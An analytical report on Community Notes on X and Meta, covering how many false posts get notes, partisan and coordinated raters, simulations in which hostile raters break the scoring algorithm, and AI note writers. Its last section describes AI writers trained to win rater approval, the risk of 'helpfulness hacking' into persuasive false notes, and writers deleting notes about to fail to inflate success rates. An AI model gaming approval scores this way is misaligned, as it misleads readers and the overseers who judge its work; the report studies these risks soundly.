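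These shares don't measure recall, because a platform should reject bad notes and a post needs only one successful note, even if ten volunteers write one. X's rules also keep notes that mark a post as "not misleading" off the post, however well raters like them. By October 2026 volunteers had written 3.13 million notes, of which 8.5% had a "helpful" verdict. Without the "not misleading" notes, the share is 10.6%.

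Counting posts instead of notes comes closer to measuring recall, the share of false posts that get a published note. Mohammadi and colleagues found that 13.55% of posts with at least one proposed note got a published one between January 2021 and January 2025. This figure leaves out every false post that nobody wrote a note about.

Published notes also tend to arrive late. Mohammadi and colleagues report an average delay of 26 hours. They cite another study that found an average of 15 hours, by which time a post has typically reached 80% of its audience. A few very slow notes raise these averages. In Wack and Warren's sample, the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok about the post, and about 83% appeared within a day.

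Professional fact-checkers are often slower than published notes. Laprevotte cites a study of the 2022 American midterms in which the median fact-check came out four days after the false story first appeared. Ordinary replies are faster than both notes and fact-checks. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a study of 2.2 million posts in which 99.3% of the misleading ones had a reply debunking them within two hours. However, readers have no easy way to tell a good reply from a bad one.

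### How many false posts carry a note

Estimates of recall depend heavily on how researchers choose the false posts.

NewsGuard found that 93.1% of false posts about the 2026 midterms carried no note, based on claims that had already spread widely. Its tracker listed 382 appearances of 27 false claims on 12 platforms, according to EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that posts spreading 23 of the 27 claims went unflagged on X, so the 13 notes that did appear seem to have covered only a few claims. The Straits Times reports that X's owner, Elon Musk, had promoted at least four of the claims without receiving a note.

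Election falsehoods have eager supporters on one side, so they are among the hardest subjects for a system that requires opponents to agree. NewsGuard's sample therefore probably understates the share of all false posts that get notes. The sample's exact size is also unclear, because 13 posts with notes and 93.1% without imply about 188 posts, while the tracker's figures imply about 210 appearances on X.

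Before the 2024 election, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk's company had sued, used a more forgiving sample of 283 misleading posts. Accurate notes existed but did not appear on 209 of them, or 74% (Fortune, 2024). The group counted a note as accurate if it matched independent fact-checks, cited reputable sources and explained why the post was misleading (Social Media Today). The sample seems to include only posts for which a volunteer had written an accurate note, so it leaves out the posts that volunteers missed.

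*Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) instead looks at posts that professionals had fact-checked. Of the Instagram posts fact-checked by the American bureau of the news agency AFP since April 2025, 3.0% carried a note, compared with 20.5% of those on X. AFP's journalists look for claims that matter and that they can check. Many of these are contentious, such as claims about children's vaccines or voter fraud, which makes agreement on a note harder. But each post already had a fact-check that volunteers could link to, which should have made writing a note easier.

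The gap between the platforms is wide, but the Instagram and X posts were different, and Meta's system is much newer. Meta replied that it labels twice as many posts a day as its old American fact-checking programme did. That can be true even if almost none of the posts AFP checks get a note, since volunteers may be writing about other things.

Wack and Warren sampled posts that ordinary users had questioned. They took a random 10% of replies that asked Grok for a check in phrases such as "is this true", and kept the posts they replied to if those were still online in August 2026 and were not themselves replies. Of these 29,294 posts, 3.3% displayed a note, as did 7.0% of those that Grok judged false. Leaving out deleted posts probably lowers both figures, because some authors delete a post after a note appears on it.

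| Posts in the sample | Share with a published note |
|---|---|
| False midterm posts on X in NewsGuard's count, 2026 | 6.9% |
| Posts on X that users questioned and Grok judged false, 2026 | 7.0% |
| Posts on X with at least one proposed note, 2021–2025 | 13.55% |
| Posts on X that AFP's American bureau fact-checked, 2025–2026 | 20.5% |
| Misleading election posts on X with an accurate proposed note, 2024 | 26% |
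| Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau fact-checked, 2025–2026 | 3.0% |

Estimates of the share of false posts on X that get a published note range from about 7% to 26%. The higher estimates come from samples in which someone had already done part of the work.

In Wack and Warren's data, only about a quarter of the posts that Grok judged false received a note calling them misleading, and X displayed a note on 27.5% of that quarter. If X had published every one of these notes, good or bad, recall would have risen from 7% to about 25%. Lowering the threshold for publishing notes can't help with the other three quarters, because nobody wrote a note calling those posts misleading.

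Coverage is somewhat better when posts are weighted by likes. Posts with a displayed note made up 3.3% of the sample but received 5.3% of its likes.

### Sixty notes on one rumour

After the Los Angeles mayoral primary on 2 June 2026, posts on X falsely claimed that a batch of 24,000 votes included none for Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate. The Associated Press's automatic feed had updated one group of candidates sixty seconds before another, and someone took a screenshot between the two updates. Pratt received 21,870 votes across both updates, more than either of his main rivals. County records confirmed this, and the Trump administration's prosecutor in Los Angeles called the claim false.

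In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) examined the 60 notes that people had written on 29 posts by 10 June. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one notes correctly debunked the claim, many with links to the official results, but X published none.

NoteTracker, a research tool that separates deadlocked notes from those with too few ratings, classified nearly all of these notes as deadlocked. DiResta concludes that when one side badly wants to believe a claim, its raters can in effect veto the correction. X's scoring formula does allow this. But a deadlock doesn't show why people voted as they did, and some may have rejected a note for its wording or source. X can also change a note's status for two weeks after it is written, so a few may have passed after DiResta downloaded the data, though by then most people had already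 seen the posts.

The ratings did keep some bad notes from appearing. Eight of the 60 notes argued that the rumour was true, and X's own AI drafting tool produced a note that confirmed the screenshot without checking the claim behind it. In this case the system published no false notes and no corrections, so its precision was undefined and its recall was zero.

A deadlock is sometimes a reasonable outcome. In Mohammadi and colleagues' data, the post with the most notes showed Donald Trump's mugshot from August 2023 above a slogan about election interference. It had 90 notes, and X published none of them. The slogan is mainly a political opinion, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it needs a correction. X labels reasonable and unreasonable deadlocks alike as "needs more ratings", so a researcher has to read the notes to tell them apart.

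### Published notes that are not corrections

Meta's notes on American politics around the 2026 midterms had almost the opposite problem. Some corrected politicians' claims, but many were not fact-checks and added unnecessary context or an opinion. Mantzarlis collected 6,519 notes that Meta published on Facebook, Instagram and Threads between 4 October and 3 November, and used an AI model to sort them by subject. Mantzarlis checked 5% by hand and agreed with the model on 90% of those. About a quarter of the notes, 1,669, were about American politics.

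The collection seems nearly complete, since it averages 210 notes a day and Meta says it publishes about 240. But it contains no rejected notes, because Meta does not release them, so nobody outside the company can check whether Meta rejected accurate corrections, as X did in Los Angeles.

These notes also show a weakness in how researchers measure precision. A panel of experts would mark a note as accurate if everything in it is true, even if the post contained no error. By that standard, a platform could reach 100% precision without correcting anything. A stricter test would count a note as right only if it is true and the post is misleading without it. Meta would probably score lower on that test than on simple accuracy.

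Neither platform's sample of published notes shows how often people wrongly doubt true posts. Of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% to be true. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts in the sample, and raters found these helpful more often than notes that called a post misleading (60.6% of ratings against 50.0%). X displayed none of the confirming notes because of its rule on "not misleading" notes. Wack and Warren suggest testing whether such notes help readers if they meet the same standard of agreement. A confirming note could also mislead, for example by saying that a photograph is real when somebody has posted it to imply something false.

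### What a note does to sharing

In the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) published the most detailed study of how notes affect a post's spread. They followed about 40,000 posts for which volunteers had proposed notes. For each post that received a published note, they built a comparison from posts that had spread similarly but had none. After a note appeared, a post got about 46% fewer reposts and about 14% fewer views than its comparison.

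Over a post's whole life, the effect was much smaller, with 11% to 12% fewer reposts. The two figures are consistent if only about a quarter of the reposts would normally have come after the note, which agrees with the evidence on delays. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X*, also found that notes reduce reposts, particularly for posts with images or video. Only 13.5% of the notes that X eventually published were in place by the time the post had reached half of its total spread.

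This kind of comparison can't rule out every other difference between posts with and without notes. But Twitter's early experiments, which showed notes to only some users, support the same conclusion. People who saw the notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or share the post, according to Mohammadi and colleagues.

Several studies found that people delete more posts after receiving a note, but Wirtschafter and Majumder found no difference in early 2023. Their study covered only the first few months after the expansion, when X had published far fewer notes.

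Notes do little to reduce the overall spread of false posts because few false posts get one. If 7% of false posts get a note, and each of those loses 12% of its reposts, notes prevent less than 1% of all reposts of false posts. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since notes tend to appear on popular posts. Laprevotte cites a study of the system's gradual introduction that found only limited reductions in overall engagement with misinformation.

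### Why X keeps the bar high

X's designers accept that many false posts get no note in order to keep published notes accurate and protect readers' trust. One of them, Keith Coleman, argued in a statement to Engadget (*X's Community Notes feature has one job*, 2024) that notes are effective because of their quality.

Suppose X now publishes 1,000 notes, of which 975 are accurate, and a lower threshold would add another 1,000, of which 900 are accurate. The change would add nine accurate notes for every wrong one, almost doubling the number of accurate notes to 1,875, but it would also multiply the number of wrong ones by five, from 25 to 125. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how quickly people lose trust in notes, which the studies of sharing don't measure because they cover only notes that passed the current threshold.

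The high bar for publication may also discourage the people who write notes. In *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025) compared people whose first note scored just above the 0.40 threshold for publication with those whose first note scored just below it, the same method as in the study of Wikipedia's coloured flags. Having the first note published made people 5% more likely to write another.

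Volunteers are leaving faster than they used to. Indicator reports that 67% of people who wrote their first note in January 2024 wrote another within four months, compared with 54% of those who started in February 2025. The falling publication rate can explain very little of this. Even if the study's "5%" means five percentage points, a drop from 13.1% to 8.2% would reduce the share who write again by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Repeated rejections may discourage people more than a single one, but the study looked only at first notes.

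Losing a few prolific writers would matter more than losing many beginners. In 2024 the top 1% of writers wrote almost a third of all published notes, and the top 7.5% wrote half. Three quarters of the false posts in Wack and Warren's sample never received a note calling them misleading, so X depends on these writers at least as much as on the threshold for publishing notes to increase the share of false posts that get notes.

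## What biased and coordinated raters do to the helpfulness score

Some good notes stay unpublished because of how people rate them. Raters may favour their own political side without meaning any harm, or they may rate dishonestly to keep a correction off a post. The helpfulness score discounts the part of a rating that the rater's viewpoint explains, but it doesn't measure motives.

### Partisan rating in the early programme

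Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand studied ratings from Birdwatch, the first version of Community Notes, in *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other* (2022). According to *Characterizing and Predicting Social Correction on Twitter* (2023), they found that participants tended to judge tweets from the other political side negatively and to rate notes by people on that side as unhelpful.

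The participants still chose sensible tweets to check. Professional fact-checkers reviewed 57 tweets that participants had flagged as misleading, and at least one professional agreed on 86% of them, MIT Sloan reports. This test is lenient, because the other professionals could disagree. But it makes sense that people who dislike a politician look hard for that politician's mistakes and find real ones, though they may be poor judges of a note that corrects their own side.

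Twitter later introduced bridging to deal with this problem, but writers still favour their own side. Andreou and Sirivianos found a correlation of 0.54 between writers' political positions and those of their notes, so raters on the other side are inclined to oppose many notes from the start.

### Notes that disappear after publication

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs) tracks 43,782 notes that X published between late 2022 and mid-2024. Of these, 30.2% later lost their "helpful" status and disappeared. The odds of disappearing were about 18% higher for notes on political posts than for notes on other posts, and about 31% lower for notes on science.

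When a note was published, the number of ratings jumped by 39% overall, by 90% for notes that later disappeared and by 17% for those that stayed up. Most of the new ratings were favourable. But raters who had usually disagreed with the note's writer became more negative, especially about notes that later disappeared. These raters supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in the four hours before and after publication.

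When the researchers recalculated the scores without the opponents' ratings, the notes that had disappeared gained the most. They concluded that partisan or strategic rating explains the disappearances better than poor quality does. The recalculation is weak evidence for this, because bridging is supposed to lower a note's score when opponents object. Leaving out the objections would raise the score of a bad note as well as a good one. Their better evidence is that opponents also turned against notes that cited high-quality sources.

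Some notes would probably have disappeared even if every rater had been fair, because a note can get through when its first few ratings are favourable by chance. X now delays new notes, so the share that disappears may have fallen since 2024.

Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs acknowledge that their data can't separate individual bias from coordination, a problem that also arises with mass reporting.

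### The influence of very active raters

Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, examined about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million volunteers and found that 20% of raters had given about 80% of the ratings. Active raters also returned to notes on the same authors' posts. In a sample of posts by people with a known party, the number of different authors per rater levelled off at about 430, compared with 970 when the researchers shuffled the authors at random.

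The most active raters also appeared the most partisan. Raters as a whole leaned very slightly Democratic, while the most active tenth split into two widely separated groups and leaned Republican overall. Nudo and colleagues inferred these leanings from the ratings themselves, counting a "helpful" rating on a correction of a Democrat's post as a sign of leaning Republican. A fair rater who happened to see good corrections of only one party would therefore look partisan. Less active raters may also look more moderate than they are, because a short record contains more noise.

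To measure the busiest raters' influence, the researchers removed them and ran X's algorithm again. Without the ten most active people, 4,587 of 152,565 published notes, or 3%, lost their status, and 7,768 rejected notes were no longer rejected. Removing 10,000 people had a much larger effect. (The paper gives this group as about 0.007% of raters, but 10,000 out of 1.3 million is 0.77%.)

These results show that many verdicts depend on a few people, but not that those people made the verdicts worse. Some notes are so close to the threshold that removing ten active, fair raters would also unpublish them. The researchers also let the algorithm rescore old notes, although X locks a note's status after two weeks.

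Active raters may have more influence than their number of ratings alone would give them. Andreou and Sirivianos point out that the model estimates these raters' viewpoints with the most certainty, so their bias may have the most effect on which notes pass. They warn that recruiting people to get more ratings, without seeking a range of viewpoints, could worsen the imbalance.

### A simulation with known answers

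Nobody knows the true quality of every note on X, so real ratings can't show how often X's algorithm is wrong. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore simulated both the notes and the raters. They gave each note a true helpfulness and viewpoint, and each rater a leniency and viewpoint, then used these values, with some randomness, to generate ratings in roughly the same proportions as on X. They ran X's open-source algorithm on the ratings alone and compared its decisions with the true values.

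A note counted as good if its true helpfulness and viewpoint values passed X's thresholds. The researchers measured the share of good notes that the algorithm withheld and the share of published notes that were bad. All the raters in this table were honest.

| | Everyone rates every note | Realistic, sparse ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Raters | 2,000 | 10,750 |
| Average ratings per note | 2,000 | 92 |
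| Good notes withheld | 1.3% | Over 40% in most settings, 30–40% in the mildest |
| Published notes that were bad | 7.0% | 30–40% in the mildest setting, almost 80% in the worst |

When ratings were sparse, the average rater had rated fewer than 1% of the notes. With so few ratings, the algorithm has little evidence of whether a favourable rating reflects a good note or a lenient rater, and its penalties keep the scores of notes with few ratings low. When raters varied widely in leniency, the algorithm withheld more than 80% of the good notes. It also did worse when raters mostly rated notes from their own side.

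Sparse ratings may not explain the whole difference between the columns, because the notes' true helpfulness also varied only half as much in the test where everyone rated everything.

### When hostile raters take over the consensus

Truong and colleagues then added hostile raters, who rated bad notes honestly but reversed their ratings of good ones. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the algorithm published only bad notes.

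For example, suppose that, ignoring the penalties, the overall average and a typical rater's leniency add up to 0.5. A note then needs an average rating of 0.90 to reach a helpfulness score of 0.40. If 88% of raters call a note helpful and 12% dishonestly call it unhelpful, its average is 0.88 and its score is 0.38. The hostile raters come from both sides, so the model can't attribute their ratings to viewpoint.

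X filters out raters who disagree with too many final verdicts. This works while hostile raters are rare, because good notes still get published and each one counts against the people who rejected it. Once hostile raters exceed about 12% of the total, good notes no longer receive a "helpful" verdict, so there are no such verdicts for hostile raters to contradict. They also match the verdicts on bad notes, which they rate honestly. A filter based on final verdicts can therefore fail long before hostile raters are a majority, because a "helpful" verdict requires far more than majority support.

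In the simulation, every published note was bad because hostile raters blocked the good ones. They had little effect on the fraction of bad notes that got published. Suppose that the algorithm normally publishes 3,000 good notes and 1,500 bad ones. If hostile raters block all the good notes, bad notes rise from a third of published notes to 100%, although there are still 1,500 of them.

Hostile raters who targeted only one side needed to make up about 20% of all raters to block all of that side's good notes. The published share of that side's notes fell from about 20% to 1%, while the other side's notes were unaffected. If honest raters were also polarised or chose notes by political side, hostile raters making up as few as 5% of the total could block nine out of ten good notes. In these tests, the filter also removed more honest raters than hostile ones, even when it caught many of the hostile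 raters.

Coordinated raters may also try to get bad notes published. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Stanford and X, found that small groups could make opposing sides appear to agree. X has deployed countermeasures.

### How realistic the simulation is

The 12% figure depends on saboteurs recognising every good note and reversing their ratings every time. When they did so only about 70% of the time, it took more than 20% of raters to break the system. On X, 12% of raters would be more than 150,000 people, but a campaign against a single note would need far fewer, since only that note's raters matter. Nobody has measured how many of X's raters are hostile, but X does publish accurate notes, so its system can't have broken down completely, as the simulated one did.

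The definition of a bad note also makes the results look worse than they are. A note with a true helpfulness of 0.39 counts as bad, and so does a helpful note whose viewpoint is slightly outside the limits. Without hostile raters or other biases, the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the notes that should have been published, so most of the errors must have been near misses. These errors don't contradict the finding that doctors judged almost all of X's published vaccine notes to be accurate, because the simulation doesn't model factual accuracy.

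Truong and colleagues used the algorithm as it stood in June 2025, with simulated raters who gave no reasons for their ratings. The simulation therefore leaves out X's checks that use those reasons, as well as later safeguards. Adding them might not save many good notes, because most of the safeguards that Selvam and colleagues describe hold back notes whose support looks suspicious. This protects readers from bad notes but doesn't help good notes that hostile raters have blocked. An exception is the removal of ratings from accounts that behave suspiciously alike, which can help in both cases.

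Field evidence supports the claim that X withholds many good notes. Laprevotte found about 179,000 unpublished notes that needed only more ratings, and X has published roughly 266,000 notes. If all of these notes are good, X has withheld about 40% of the good ones, much the same as in the simulation. This estimate is rough, because some of the unpublished notes were probably lucky in their first ratings and the count leaves out good notes that failed for other reasons. It also covers only a shortage of ratings, so it doesn't test whether the simulation is right about sabotage.

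### What defences cost

A platform can make manipulation harder by raising the threshold or requiring more ratings, but this delays honest notes and prevents more of them from ever appearing. Stricter identity checks exclude some legitimate volunteers, and tests to block automated accounts slow down everyone else. Selvam and colleagues prefer X's comparison with randomly invited raters because it lets everyone rate.

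Laprevotte's precedent rule gives an idea of how many notes a safeguard can hold back. With its safeguard against one more strongly opposed rater, the rule added 35,945 notes to those that X published. Without it, the rule would have added 139,019. Randomly invited raters gave favourable ratings 82.7% of the time for the larger group and 85.8% for the smaller one. The safeguard therefore held back about 103,000 notes and raised approval by three percentage points. It also gave some protection against sabotage, which the approval figures don't measure.

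Protecting notes from suppression can also make it easier for coordinated accounts to get notes published. In Laprevotte's tests, adding the new rule to X's system reduced the share of targeted notes that a single established account could suppress from 24.4% to 5.6%. But it raised the share of chosen notes that five accounts could get published from 4.0% to 17.7%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to publish a bad note than to lose a good one.

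Some defences are meant to avoid the trade-off by giving better raters more influence. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) multiplies the note's helpfulness in X's formula by a new number for each rater, called sensitivity, and leaves the other terms unchanged. Sensitivity measures how closely a person's ratings follow the estimated quality of notes, after accounting for the person's leniency and viewpoint. Someone with a sensitivity of 0 has no influence on a note's helpfulness score. X's current formula in effect gives everyone a sensitivity of 1.

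On notes with many ratings from the months before the 2024 American election, this method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the accuracy of X's formula. When the researchers added simulated coordinated raters to real data, the targeted notes' scores also changed much less. These results are promising because faster verdicts and better protection usually conflict. But the researchers had no independent list of good notes, so for real notes "accurate" means consistent with the ratings as a whole. The method also estimates which raters are sensitive from the same ratings it uses to estimate quality. If hostile raters shifted the quality estimate far enough, they could gain influence, much as they escape X's filter.

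A platform can also watch for a sudden, steep fall in the publication of one side's notes, which Truong and colleagues suggest could reveal a campaign against them. The platform would need a reliable way to tell which side a note belongs to, but the model's own estimates of viewpoint become less accurate during an attack.

A poor choice of defence would hurt small language communities most. Andreou and Sirivianos advise against lowering the threshold for them, even though their shortage of raters might make that seem fair, because a coordinated group is easiest to assemble in a small, close-knit community. They recommend recruiting more raters in those languages, and suggest that machine translation could let speakers of other languages rate the notes too.

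### Whether open data helps attackers

Anyone who wants to manipulate notes can study X's published algorithm and ratings, though a 48-hour delay keeps outsiders from following ratings as they come in.

So far the openness has probably helped defenders more than attackers. Independent researchers used it to measure how many notes disappear and how much depends on the busiest raters, and work by Stanford and X led to a new safeguard before the researchers published their findings. Truong and colleagues could not run the same tests on Meta or TikTok because neither company gave access to its data or algorithm. But the evidence is one-sided, because researchers publish the weaknesses they find while successful attackers have reason to keep quiet, and several of the people who defend X's openness work there. X could keep some detection settings secret, as Waze does with its limits on rapid editing,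 and still publish the ratings that researchers need.

Meta told the Oversight Board that it plans to release data comparable to X's, including the ratings for each note. In March 2026 the Board had only general figures, which Meta had supplied in confidence. The Board advised Meta to keep Community Notes out of countries with a history of large disinformation networks until data show that its safeguards work, and out of countries in crisis or prolonged conflict altogether.

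## AI systems that write notes to win raters' approval

On 2 September 2025 X accepted its first AI note writer, an automated account that submits notes for volunteers to rate. By the following May, eight AI accounts were writing 50.3% of the notes visible on X, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. An AI system can optimise for the helpfulness score much harder than a volunteer who wants to get notes published, because it can learn from millions of ratings rather than a few dozen past attempts and then write hundreds of notes a day.

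### From a request to a published note

AI writers work from lists of posts that users have questioned, either with X's request button or by asking Grok whether a post is true. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, a paper by X's team, describes four lists. The shortest contains the posts with the strongest demand, about 430 a day, and the longest contains about 24,400 a day.

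In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker document every step of an AI note writer they built at MIT. The program first collected a post's text and images, then used Grok to search the web and X for evidence. GPT-5-mini then decided whether to write a note. It turned down 29.0% of posts because readers were unlikely to find them misleading, and 6.9% because there was too little evidence. If it went ahead, it drafted a note, and the program checked the note's length, its links and a prediction of how raters would respond. Volunteers saw that an AI had written the note, but X scored their ratings in the usual way.

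The largest AI writer, X's own Community Writer, is much more selective. In four weeks of June 2026 it received 682,889 posts from the longest list. A model that predicts which posts will get a published note discarded 83% of them. The Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787 of the rest, but its filters blocked most of the drafts, and it submitted notes on only 8,981 posts. X published notes on 946 of these.

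After the Community Writer submits a note, it checks the note's ratings every minute. Once the note has three ratings, the system can delete it if another model predicts with high confidence that the note will fail.

### Access that depends on past ratings

A new AI writer must pass three tests on its 50 most recent notes before volunteers see any of its work. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a classifier that detects harassment and abuse. The third test uses ClaimOpinion, a small model trained on past ratings and verdicts, to predict whether raters will find the notes helpful. A working link can lead to a page that doesn't support the note, so a writer could pass all three tests with false notes.

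X then sets a daily limit based on the writer's hit rate:

hit rate = (published notes − rejected notes) ÷ notes submitted

The main version of this calculation leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. A writer with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500. Doubling the hit rate can therefore raise a writer's net gain from about 5 published notes a day to about 100. On the same basis, X publishes 10.4% of human notes and rejects 9.0%, which gives a hit rate of 1.4%. An AI writer with that record could usually submit only five notes a day.

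The limit protects volunteers from a flood of poor notes, but it also gives developers a strong reason to predict what raters will like. X helps them by scoring drafts before submission. It allows 90 requests every 15 minutes, according to its developer documentation, so a program could rewrite and test drafts thousands of times a day.

### Training writers on community ratings

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025), three of whom worked on Community Notes at X, proposed training AI writers on the ratings themselves. Their method would train a model to predict how different kinds of users would rate a note, combine these predictions into an expected helpfulness score, and adjust the writer to raise that score. Because the score rewards agreement between users who usually disagree, the writer should learn to appeal to both sides instead of to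 a majority.

The main risk, which the researchers themselves called "helpfulness hacking", is that a writer trained this way could become very good at producing notes that are persuasive and seem neutral but are false. A capable model could also find respectable-looking sources for almost any claim, which would make its errors harder for volunteers to spot. The researchers also worried that AI writers would settle on one bland, inoffensive style, so they suggested rewarding notes that try something new.

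X has since put part of the proposal into practice. CN Grok, one of the Community Writer's two models, received extra training based on what people had previously found helpful. X's team doesn't describe the training in enough detail to show how closely it follows the 2025 proposal.

Predictions of approval also guide most of the Community Writer's other decisions. It takes up to three drafts from each model and keeps the one with the highest ClaimOpinion score. A separate model estimates whether X will publish the note, and another compares it with 100 recently published notes and 100 that failed. One filter does check evidence directly. If a note says a photograph is old, for example, the filter looks for exactly the same photograph on the page the note cites.

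Researchers outside X are building similar tools. In *COMMUNITYNOTES*, Xing, Nakov and colleagues (2026) released a dataset of 104,000 posts for predicting whether a note is helpful and why. Laprevotte cites a system that merges several volunteers' notes into a "supernote" and picks the best version using a model trained to predict helpfulness.

These models predict approval, which is itself a proxy for accuracy. Suppose that a writer drafts 900 accurate notes and 100 false ones, and that X publishes 20% of the accurate notes and 4% of the false ones, or 180 and 4 notes. If training makes the writer more convincing and those rates rise to 30% and 15%, X publishes 270 accurate notes and 15 false ones. The writer's publication rate rises from 18.4% to 28.5%, which earns it a higher daily limit, but the share of its published notes that are false also rises, from 2.2% to 5.3%.

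### Two evaluations with opposite results

Two evaluations of AI notes on X reached opposite conclusions about whether X publishes them more often than human notes. One is *AI Writers on Community Notes*, by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, and the other is Li and Bakker's test of their own AI writer.

| | R Street Institute | Li and Bakker |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2025 to March 2026 | November 2025 to January 2026 |
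| AI notes | 31,464, by 24 accounts | 1,614, by one system |
| Human notes | About 392,000, on any post | 1,332, on posts that the AI system also wrote about |
| AI notes published | 18.0% | 13.07% |
| Human notes published | 8.9% | 18.02% |
| AI notes rejected | 2.3% | 1.12% |
| Human notes rejected | 4.1% | 4.13% |

The choice of posts probably explains most of the reversal. On the posts that Li and Bakker's system chose, X published human notes about twice as often as R Street found for human notes in general. Users had already questioned these posts and the system had found relevant evidence, so a successful note was probably easier to write, whoever wrote it. Choosing such posts is a useful skill, but R Street's comparison can't separate it from skill at writing notes.

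R Street's human publication rate is also low because it includes notes whose writers said the post was not misleading, which X never displays. These made up 17.6% of the human notes, and without them the rate would be about 10.9%. R Street counted as AI only the accounts that use X's official route for AI writers, so its human notes probably include some from other automated accounts. One such account, which warns people about deceptive websites, had written more than 50,000 notes in a year, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025).

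Li and Bakker's raw figures are instead biased against the AI notes. Their system had to wait until enough users had questioned a post, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The median human note received 51 ratings and the median AI note 22, and X's formula lowers the helpfulness scores of notes with few ratings. About half the AI notes were also on posts with no human note, which may have attracted less attention.

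When Li and Bakker allowed for these differences, the gap in publication rates nearly disappeared. Among notes with at least 50 ratings, X published 29.4% of the AI notes and 28.8% of the human ones. Publication brings in more ratings, so this check isn't perfect. But the rates were also close for notes written within an hour of each other on the same post, at 21.6% for AI notes and 22.8% for human ones.

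The AI notes received higher individual ratings than the human notes. Li and Bakker compared ratings on X's scale from 0 to 1, after allowing for how generous each rater was and how well liked each note was. Politically neutral and left-leaning raters both rated AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters rated them only about 0.01 higher. X publishes a note only if raters from both sides support it, which may be one reason the better ratings did not lead to more published notes.

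Li and Bakker also recalculated helpfulness scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. In another check, they paired each AI note with each human note on the same post, and the AI note scored higher in 52.3% of pairs. But a post with ten human notes counts ten times in this figure. When they gave every post equal weight, the AI notes scored higher only 46.4% of the time.

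The evidence suggests that a well-built AI writer can match volunteers on the same posts and please many raters slightly more. It doesn't support R Street's conclusion that AI notes are twice as good at getting through the rating process. Li and Bakker tested only one system, whereas R Street found large differences between AI writers. Gong and Wu's *Characterizing AI Fact-Checkers and Their Contributions on Community Notes* (2026), which Li and Bakker cite, describes the AI writers on X as a group.

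### A success rate that leaves out most notes

R Street argued that publication rates understate quality because many notes never get enough ratings. It therefore introduced a "verdict success rate":

verdict success rate = published notes ÷ (published notes + rejected notes)

By this measure, AI notes succeeded 88.8% of the time and human notes 68.5%. But the rate counts only notes that had received a verdict, which leaves out about 80% of the AI notes (6,391 of 31,464 had one) and about 87% of the human notes.

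Some of the missing notes had too few ratings, but others had plenty and divided the two sides. Suppose a writer produces 100 highly partisan notes, and X publishes 10, rejects 1 and leaves 89 without a verdict because the two sides disagree. The verdict success rate is 10 out of 11, or 91%, although 90 of the 100 notes failed to win agreement.

Verdict success rate can reverse the ranking of writers. In Li and Bakker's sample, X published a smaller share of AI notes than of human notes, but it also rejected so few AI notes that their verdict success rate works out at about 92%, compared with 81% for human notes.

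A writer can also raise this rate by deleting notes that are about to fail. If X would publish 20 notes and reject 10, the rate is 67%. If the writer first deletes 8 of the 10 that would be rejected, the rate rises to 91%, though readers see no more notes than before. R Street's data end before X described the Community Writer's deletions, so deletions may have had little effect on its figures, but they would distort the same measure now. X's own hit rate largely avoids the problem because deleted notes still count as submissions.

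R Street then used the verdict success rate as a forecast. It identified 7,040 AI notes that were short of ratings and estimated that X would publish about 6,193 of them, or 88%, if volunteers rated them all. That is probably far too many. Among Li and Bakker's AI notes with at least 50 ratings, X published only 29.4%. At that rate, X would publish about 2,070 of the 7,040 notes. The true number could be higher, since R Street had excluded notes that X had blocked for dividing raters, but notes that volunteers ignore are unlikely to be as good as those that have already received a verdict.

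### What nobody checked

Neither R Street nor Li and Bakker had independent experts check whether the AI notes were true. X's team evaluated its Community Writer by ratings, views and speed. The expert check of vaccine notes dates from 2024, before X allowed AI systems to write notes.

Raters' reasons for their ratings offer some indirect evidence. On posts with both kinds of note, Li and Bakker found that people who liked a note praised its sources 58.2% of the time if an AI had written it and 51.2% if a human had. Critics complained of argumentative or biased language in 15.4% of ratings of AI notes and 22.3% of ratings of human notes. But they called AI notes incorrect slightly more often (24.0% against 22.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI notes therefore seemed better sourced and more neutral to raters, but not more accurate.

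The sources in AI notes were also somewhat better by an outside measure. Li and Bakker used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades the factual reporting of websites from 0 to 5. Sources in AI notes averaged 3.48 and those in human notes 3.21. The comparison covers only 58% of the links in AI notes and 38% of those in human notes, because the service doesn't grade the other sites. A reliable site can also fail to support the claim it is cited for.

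Links may also be losing their value as a sign of care. Human-written notes with more links tended to get better ratings, but the number of links made no difference for AI-written notes. This may be because a volunteer who adds a second source has usually done extra work, while an AI writer can add one to every note.

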